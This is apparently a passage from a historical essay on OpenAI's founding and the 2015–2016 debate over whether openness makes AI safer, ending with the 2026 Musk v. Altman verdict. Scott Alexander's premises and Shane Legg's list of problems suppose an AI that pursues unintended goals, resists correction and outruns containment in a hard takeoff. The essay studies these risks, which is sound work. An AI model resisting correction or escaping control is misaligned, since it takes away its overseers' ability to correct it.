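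LeCun ran a rival laboratory, and his employer had a much more obvious commercial interest in AI. He was still right that being a non-profit did not remove such interests, though YC mattered less than he feared and never paid its share of the pledge. OpenAI wrote on a later mission page that it would pursue its mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". The strongest commercial pressure eventually came from OpenAI's own need for money, which LeCun had not mentioned.

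Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, worried about what Brockman and Sutskever had said about patents. Brockman said OpenAI would not patent anything in the near term but was "open to changing tactics" later, and might, for example, patent an idea to stop anyone else from doing so. Etzioni thought the patent system existed for profit. "This makes me wonder where they're really going", he said.

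If OpenAI kept its promise to share its patents, Etzioni had less to worry about than he thought, because a patent that everyone may use earns its owner little. But his suspicion was understandable, since Brockman now described patents as a tactic that OpenAI could revise whenever it thought the world would benefit.

### Researchers on long-term risk

The founders had justified OpenAI partly by the damage that human-level AI might do. The clearest evidence of how seriously the field took that idea comes from "Algorithms Among Us", a NIPS symposium on the effects of machine learning on society. The NIPS (2015) conference book dates the symposia to Thursday 10 December, the day before the announcement, so this one helps show what prominent researchers thought before they had OpenAI to react to.

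Krakovna, who helped to organise it, described three panels, on near-term effects, on how long it might take to reach general AI, and on research that would help to make AI beneficial. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, was the most dismissive of distant dangers. He had often compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and this time he compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. He still thought somebody should work on long-term safety, though the work didn't appeal to him.

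Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, pointed out that if nobody can see beyond five years, as Ng argued, then nobody can rule out general AI within 20. This is a good reply to anyone who finds this uncertainty reassuring, but it does not show that general AI is likely in that time.

LeCun compared the path to general AI to a journey through foggy mountains, where travellers can see some of the peaks ahead but not how many more are hidden behind them. He also expected advanced AI to be unlike humans and warned against picturing it as a person.

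Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that AI safety was both overblown and underemphasised. He said the dangers were not as close as the media suggested, but the research problems were hard and deserved more thought and money. The problems he named were keeping a system's goals stable, making sure people can interrupt it, containing it during testing, and turning thought experiments about dangerous AI into precise problems.

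The panellists also disagreed about the more immediate question of whether people need to understand how a system reaches its decisions. Percy Liang thought they did, because researchers have to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. LeCun thought the main benefit of such understanding was greater reliability, which he expected to get by other means without making systems less effective. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft said the field first needed to define more clearly what it meant to understand a system.

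The sharpest disagreement was therefore over how much attention long-term risk deserved at the time. None of these speakers is recorded as calling the danger imminent, and even Ng wanted someone to study it. Karpathy took a similar position the following week, telling Fan that he saw no threat from AI in the next five or ten years beyond the effects of relying more on automation, but that he was much less certain about later decades. He found even a one per cent chance of "something crazy" scary if a few companies had a monopoly on the technology. OpenAI was not then working on the kind of problems that Legg had listed, however. Karpathy said its team was "not currently actively working on AI safety", and much of the research it had in mind looked conventional.

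## The dispute over whether openness would make AI safer

Machine-learning researchers mostly asked how much OpenAI would add to their field. People who worried about the long-term dangers of AI asked whether spreading human-level AI widely would reduce or increase the danger if the technology could do as much harm as the founders believed.

### Many AIs against a few bad actors

The founders wrote in the announcement that AI should be widely distributed, but they barely argued for it. Musk and Altman made the argument the same day, in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy for the online magazine Backchannel. In the excerpt in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk said the group would be "very focused on safety" and described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number. He thought many was probably better, especially if each AI acted as an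 extension of an individual's will.

Altman favored openness because he most feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which nothing could counteract if it went wrong or the wrong person got hold of it. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" by giving its work away. Musk said the founders had debated that "quite a bit". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, so "many, many AIs" would probably do the same.

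This only works if the AIs are about equally strong, the defenders have time to react, and people can direct the AIs they own. Altman did not mention these conditions. Brockman stated the first in March 2016, when he wrote in a draft answer for a magazine's fact-checker that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check.

The founders also expressed their fear of concentrated power in private, so it was more than publicity. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that "the distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. In February 2016 Musk complained to Brockman about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and said the company was causing him "extreme mental stress".

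### Alexander's objection

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published the best-known reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. It drew almost 800 comments. The post opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which a group of worried elites fears that one country will monopolise uranium and therefore the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, although a small mistake in building it would destroy half the world, and they send the instructions to every household.

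Alexander thought the founders were asking who would use a superhuman AI when it was far from certain that anyone could. If Dr. Evil managed to control one, he joked, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". His argument has five premises:

1. Some developers are more careful than others. "Dr. Good" will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, while "Dr. Amoral" wants to finish first.
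2. A safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one, so Dr. Amoral wins any even race.
3. A powerful AI may pursue something its makers never intended, and may resist their attempts to correct it.
4. AI may go from below human level to far above it very quickly, in what Alexander and others call a hard takeoff. Nobody would then have time to fix mistakes, and other AIs would have no time to restrain the first one.
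5. If Dr. Good publishes the basic principles before finishing the safety work, Dr. Amoral can use them immediately.

Openness therefore lets the most careless developer in the world set the pace. The best hope had been that the most capable researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, putting Dr. Good ahead in the race. Publishing their discoveries would give up that lead.

To support the third premise, Alexander pointed out that Google Maps, after years of work by excellent engineers, still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google could patch the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not accept a patch. Testing the AI early might not help much either, because a superhuman system has many more ways to cause trouble than one as intelligent as a cow.

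He defended the possibility of a hard takeoff mainly by pointing to evolution. Getting from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears took 20 million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. The second half of this comparison is weak, because people tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours, and what they lacked was mostly accumulated knowledge. His better point was that human brains seem to differ from chimpanzee brains more in size than in basic design. If so, researchers who had found the right principles might need only to add more simulated neurons. Developers did later get much better systems largely by making neural networks bigger, but it took years and enormous sums of money.

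Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and AIs were easy to control. Many AIs would then have similar abilities, and the main question would be who owned them. But he doubted that monopoly was bad enough to justify the risk. He noted that Microsoft had once seemed unbeatable but lost ground to Apple and Google, that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that governments can break up companies that grow too strong. He thought a company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond, and in that case publishing the research would also help malicious people build such an AI.

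Alexander's essay is least convincing where it compares the worst outcome of openness, human extinction, with fairly mild outcomes of monopoly. He did consider a secret corporate takeover of the world, but he answered "Fine" and moved on to whether Larry Page would make a tolerable ruler. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is both likely and nearly as bad as extinction could accept all five premises and still side with Altman.

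An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the defenders. Suppose 100 groups have the same powerful technology, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the other groups can stop nine disasters in ten, the risk falls to about 10 per cent. They would have to stop 99 in 100 to reduce it to about 1 per cent, the risk from one such group alone. In a hard takeoff they might stop none. The calculation leaves out deliberate harm by a single owner, which was the founders' main concern. It also overstates the risk if groups using the same design would tend to succeed or fail together.

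Alexander's quotation of the announcement's sentence about distributing AI lacks the word "safely", so his readers did not see that condition. He may have shortened the quotation, or OpenAI may already have edited its page.

Scott Alexander was less sure that openness was dangerous than his parable of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral suggests. Musk and Altman knew the arguments about AI risk, and people in the field had told him that competition was speeding up. He thought OpenAI might be a desperate attempt by developers who cared about safety to get ahead of several who did not. He hoped its leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

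Alexander has since softened his view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he is neutral about companies releasing their models' weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy. He explains that he and other early critics did not yet know how much computing power and scale would matter. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading developer. People who download a model today can use it, but they can't improve on it as a leading laboratory can. He also puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would give the closed models' owners some time to prepare for danger.

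Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, shared the early critics' assumption that progress towards human-level AI depended mainly on new ideas. He told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build it yet because "we lack key ideas", and that huge computer clusters mattered less. If he was right, publishing ideas was more dangerous than publishing anything else a laboratory produced.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

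Alexander took much of his argument from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the dangers of advanced AI widely known. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom examined the question more systematically and knew of no earlier academic work that addressed it directly. He pointed out that a laboratory can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and that each kind of openness has different effects.

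He expected openness to do some good in the short term. Many people can use the same software or idea at once, so giving it away spreads the benefits at little cost. But he thought the effect would be small because the leading companies already published so much.

The medium term was harder to judge. A company that can't profit from its discoveries has less reason to pay for them, so forcing everyone to be open might slow research. But companies would still have some reasons to do research and share it. An inventor gets a head start even without secrecy, and the best young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations. A laboratory that chose openness for altruistic reasons, as OpenAI said it was doing, would probably speed progress, although Bostrom cited one economic model in which an altruistic donor drives out more commercial research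 than it adds.

He worried mainly about the period just before someone built very advanced AI. Openness about code and science could narrow the gaps between competitors, and a developer with a small lead can't take safety measures that cause delay without risking that lead. A hypothetical laboratory two years ahead could spend a year on testing and still finish first. If it had published everything and led by only a month, it would lose the race by spending that year on testing. Unlike Alexander's argument, this one does not depend on anyone having bad intentions, because even careful developers might cut corners if they expected others to overtake them.

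Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and a laboratory's goals looked good in both the short and the long run. Whether openness about code and science was also good could depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today might benefit from getting advanced AI sooner, while future generations would lose far more from a catastrophe than from a delay.

In April 2016 he said that if a button could do bad things to the world, "you don't want to give it to everyone". But he also wondered how OpenAI would differ from Google or Facebook if it held back dangerous research. He conceded that its non-profit status might make a difference, and that OpenAI could reduce the chance of one group monopolising superintelligence.

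### A guarded welcome from safety researchers

Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studied how to keep very capable AI under control. He had talked to Altman and Brockman while they were assembling their team. On launch day, in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), he welcomed OpenAI and said he was optimistic that it would produce promising work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

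In November 2021 Soares crossed out that sentence. He recalled feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and writing only from the optimism. He also said he had not meant to suggest that he hoped for more research into making AI powerful. His memory may have changed in six years, but the correction is a reason not to read too much into friendly public statements from that month. Soares was also hoping to collaborate with OpenAI when he wrote the post.

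Krakovna, who liked the plan to share research but worried about its long-run effects, noticed that the commitment to share was less firm than it sounded. She quoted an OpenAI researcher who had said in an interview that "we are not obligated to share everything" and that the name was therefore "a misnomer". As she understood it, OpenAI would decide case by case what to share. She did not name the researcher, but it was probably Karpathy, who gave Fan a long interview that month. Within about two weeks of the launch, someone at OpenAI had publicly denied that the group was fully open.

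### What the founders told one another

The founders had planned from the start to withhold some work. In the June 2015 email proposing OpenAI's first governance structure, Altman told Musk they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Under the plan of 20 November, the bylaws would provide for a board vote on releasing any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. This was much like the process Alexander hoped for a month later. In his reply, Musk objected to other parts of the plan but not to this one. The emails don't show whether the rule reached the final bylaws.

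Alexander's essay reached the founders on 2 January 2016. An acquaintance of Musk's, whose name is redacted, sent him a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. The acquaintance asked for counter-arguments, and Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

Sutskever answered within an hour and offered no counter-argument. He accurately summarised Alexander's case that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything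 right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever's definition of "open" undermines the safety argument that Altman had given Levy. Many AIs can restrain a bad one, as Altman proposed, only if many people control AIs of similar strength. If one laboratory keeps the science to itself and shares the benefits, everyone may be better off, but that laboratory still has the most powerful AI. The public would then have to trust its board, much as it would have to trust Google's.

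In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. Asked whether putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection, he called the idea promising but wrote, "I wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk approved both answers.

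When Brockman discussed the limits publicly in April, he gave a less alarming reason. He said it was often better to develop an idea before publishing it, and that OpenAI would have a lot of material it was "not quite ready to release".

### Conditional or misleading?

These messages support two readings of the founding. In the first, openness was always conditional, and the founders never promised to publish everything. The announcement and the "misnomer" interview both fit this reading. In the announcement, the founders only encouraged researchers to publish, and they wanted AI distributed as widely as was safe.

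On the other reading, the founders misled the public, and the best evidence is Altman's interview with Levy. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's technology could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but that it would "just be open source". He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Three weeks earlier, he had proposed a rule to let the board block the release of dangerous technology. His answer to Levy can't have been only about harmless early research, because the question was about superhuman AI, the case in which such a rule would matter most.

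People took Altman at his word. Levy's opening paragraph described OpenAI as a venture that "vows to make its results public", and the blogger pbokelly (2015) reproduced it in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*. Alexander quoted the interview at length and based his criticism on it.

Some limits became public much later than others:

| What the founders had in mind | Earliest private record | Public statement |
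|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would not share everything | June 2015 | December 2015, in the "misnomer" interview |
| Danger could stop a release | November 2015 | 11 December 2015, but only through the word "safely" |
| OpenAI would share less as AI advanced | January 2016 | April 2018, in OpenAI's charter |
| Sharing research was partly for recruitment | January 2016 | March 2024, in Sutskever's released email |

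The announcement was therefore conditional, but Altman's account of it that day was misleading. By the end of 2015, a careful reader could have learned that OpenAI might withhold some work, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its research director saw full openness as a temporary policy, useful for hiring, or that Musk agreed. The email became widely known only when OpenAI released it in March 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison and others quoted it on their blogs.

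Musk has little ground for saying the others deceived him about openness. He answered "Agree on all" to the June plan, received the November one, and approved both Sutskever's email and Brockman's draft.

### What the lawsuit settled

Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's non-profit status more than the sharing of research, and the court never ruled on what the founders had promised. Of his original 26 claims, four remained for trial against OpenAI and its executives, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026): fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial began in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Those claims bore most directly on whether the founders had misled anyone, although they concerned Musk as a donor and not the public.

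The two main issues left were whether Altman's and Brockman's dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust that they then broke by restructuring OpenAI, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

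The jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Neither they nor the judge decided whether the founders had broken a promise. The public learned far more from the emails disclosed in the case than from the verdict.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 26 May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing that appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. By early December, no reliable public report had shown that they had filed the appeal or that the court had ruled on one. Gonzalez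 Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult to win, because when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.
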